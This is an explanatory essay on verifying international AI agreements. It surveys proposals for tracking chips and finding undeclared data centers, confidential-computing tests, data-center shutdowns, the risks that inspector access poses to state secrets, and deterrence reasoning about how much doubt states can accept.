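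Koopmanschap and Barten worry most about undeclared sites. If monitors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for these sites only at the start of the treaty. But if that search failed, the treaty would cover only the computing power that states chose to declare.

Koopmanschap and Barten say progress may be easier on tracking chips and monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones, so they do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start tracking chips immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. This requires access to the sites and enough control over the supply chain to keep new chips from disappearing on the way there.

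In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, based on chips, attached devices and people. They think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. But they warn that a cheater will choose the type of violation that is hardest to catch. If monitors would catch 95% of forbidden runs at declared sites but only 30% at hidden ones, a well-informed cheater would build a hidden site and face a 30% chance of detection. Raising the detection rate at declared sites to 99% would hardly affect that cheater.

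Baker and colleagues also doubt that any limit can last indefinitely, since better chips and methods keep making violations easier. They suggest using verification to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. This demands less of verification than a permanent ban would, because delaying a violation by two years still gives others two years to prepare.

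### When the tools could be ready

Scher and Thiergart are hopeful that states could verify many AI agreements even if they needed the agreements very soon, provided governments were willing to grant a lot of access. They think physical inspections can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Most of the methods they reviewed need years of research. One of the more promising is a secure processor, attached to existing chips, that checks what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

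Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data center computations cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They propose installing special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers and building a separate data center, checked by both sides, where inspectors could test sensitive material without removing it. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons, because the devices move around and armies will not want rivals to examine them.

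The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* reports wide disagreement among experts about monitoring built into hardware. The most optimistic estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible. The hopeful assessments are not fully independent. Miles Brundage co-wrote both *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and the report by Harack and colleagues, Scher contributed to that report, and Brundage, Harack and Scher all took part in the roundtable behind the UN brief.

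*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on November 24, recommends turning general aims into concrete claims that each country can check. The paper, written by a group from China, the United States and elsewhere, describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and says that the methods vary in maturity. It calls for further research and testing to find practical arrangements that both countries would accept, and for research on verification tools that both would trust. These proposals emphasize cooperation over watching from outside. Both countries need to trust the tools because China has little reason to rely on a monitoring device that only American engineers have examined, and vice versa.

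### Switching the chips off

If governments wanted to stop training before these tools were ready, they could shut down data centers instead of monitoring the work done there. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview dated December 1, concludes that a pause on training today would probably mean shutdowns, with inspectors and satellites checking compliance. Better tools would then let the data centers reopen for permitted work. David describes himself as a non-expert, but specialists have proposed a similar fallback. Scher and colleagues would power off any hardware whose use inspectors could not verify, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable as a last resort.

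Outside observation is much more useful if the treaty requires a site to shut down, because a thermal camera can show whether the cooling equipment is running. Running equipment would be a reason to send inspectors, whatever the chips are doing. Inspectors would still have to check, because some heat could have an innocent cause, such as maintenance.

Shutting down a site also harms everyone who uses it lawfully. Scher and colleagues want to preserve today's AI applications, which requires leaving some data centers on and verifying what they do. A treaty that tries to preserve more services has to give its inspectors more access.

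### What inspectors might learn

The Soviet Union objected to access in 1963, and political scientists have since used that objection to explain more generally why arms control is rare. In Daley's summary of the argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, a state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can expose the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of access reassures one side without endangering the other.

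For AI, the danger depends on what inspectors see. Baker and colleagues think that declaring the locations of chips is less sensitive than declaring what the chips do. A rival could use a list of data centers to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases despite the same danger. Records of how the chips are used contain the models and training methods, which a rival could use directly.

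Daley thinks treaty checks lead to demands for more checks. Each additional check may reveal valuable secrets, so states limit what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Better AI can find violations in the limited data, but it can also extract secrets from the same data. Domestic opponents of the treaty can then cite any remaining doubt to demand even more checks.

Technology that answers a question without revealing the underlying data can partly solve this problem. In one version, confidential computing, both sides first examine and approve a program. The owner supplies an encrypted model, the inspector supplies encrypted test questions, and only the approved program can decrypt either. Security features in the chip are supposed to prevent anyone from altering the program or reading its data while it runs. Both sides then receive a short result, such as "pass" or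 "fail", with a digital signature showing that it came from the approved program.

A short result can't reveal the whole model. One yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits. At one answer per second, copying it would take about 500,000 years. Smaller secrets are harder to protect, since a few well-chosen questions could reveal roughly how large a model is or whether its owner trained it on military data. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the program and on the number and type of questions.

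Chip designers including Nvidia, Huawei and Google have developed or announced versions of confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. But the UN board warns that the technology is probably not secure against every technique available to a government. If the two countries built and guarded a data center together, they would not have to rely on one side's chips in the other side's building, though each would still have to check the equipment for hidden backdoors.

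These methods mainly help at declared sites. If a monitor suspects that a military base contains hidden chips, no cryptographic test can settle the question, because the owner denies that there is anything to test. Inspectors would have to go inside, where they may see secrets unrelated to AI. States would then face much the same argument that divided them in 1963, over how many inspections to allow and how to conduct them.

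### How much doubt to accept

Panda and McKeon warn governments against building verification around the worst case. The more a technology could do, the harder it is for officials to dismiss their worst fears, such as an adversary reaching a crucial capability first. Uncertainty about that adversary can then lead to damaging decisions. They also point out that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has.

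A monitor can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. If a state compares only the gain from an undetected violation with the loss from a detected one, the chance of detection needed to deter it is:

gain ÷ (gain + loss)

If a state would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from cheating undetected, monitors need a 50% chance of catching the violation to deter it. If the loss would be nine times the gain, a 10% chance is enough. Stronger penalties can therefore make up for weaker monitoring, as long as the state believes that others will impose them.

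This reasoning fails if a state expects a successful violation to give it lasting superiority, because the gain then outweighs any penalty and even a small chance of success may be tempting. Daley similarly argues that a country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to sign an agreement and accept monitoring while it is ahead. Governments that fear a single hidden run could cause a catastrophe will also demand more certainty than governments that expect such a run to produce a somewhat better model.

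Planning for the worst case could leave such governments with no treaty, since nobody can prove that no hidden data center exists. They could instead set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous, so that only a large or long violation would matter. Daley examines a less demanding agreement, in which China and the United States would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but would not cap them. An undeclared run would still be a serious breach, but the other side could have kept developing its own models in the meantime.
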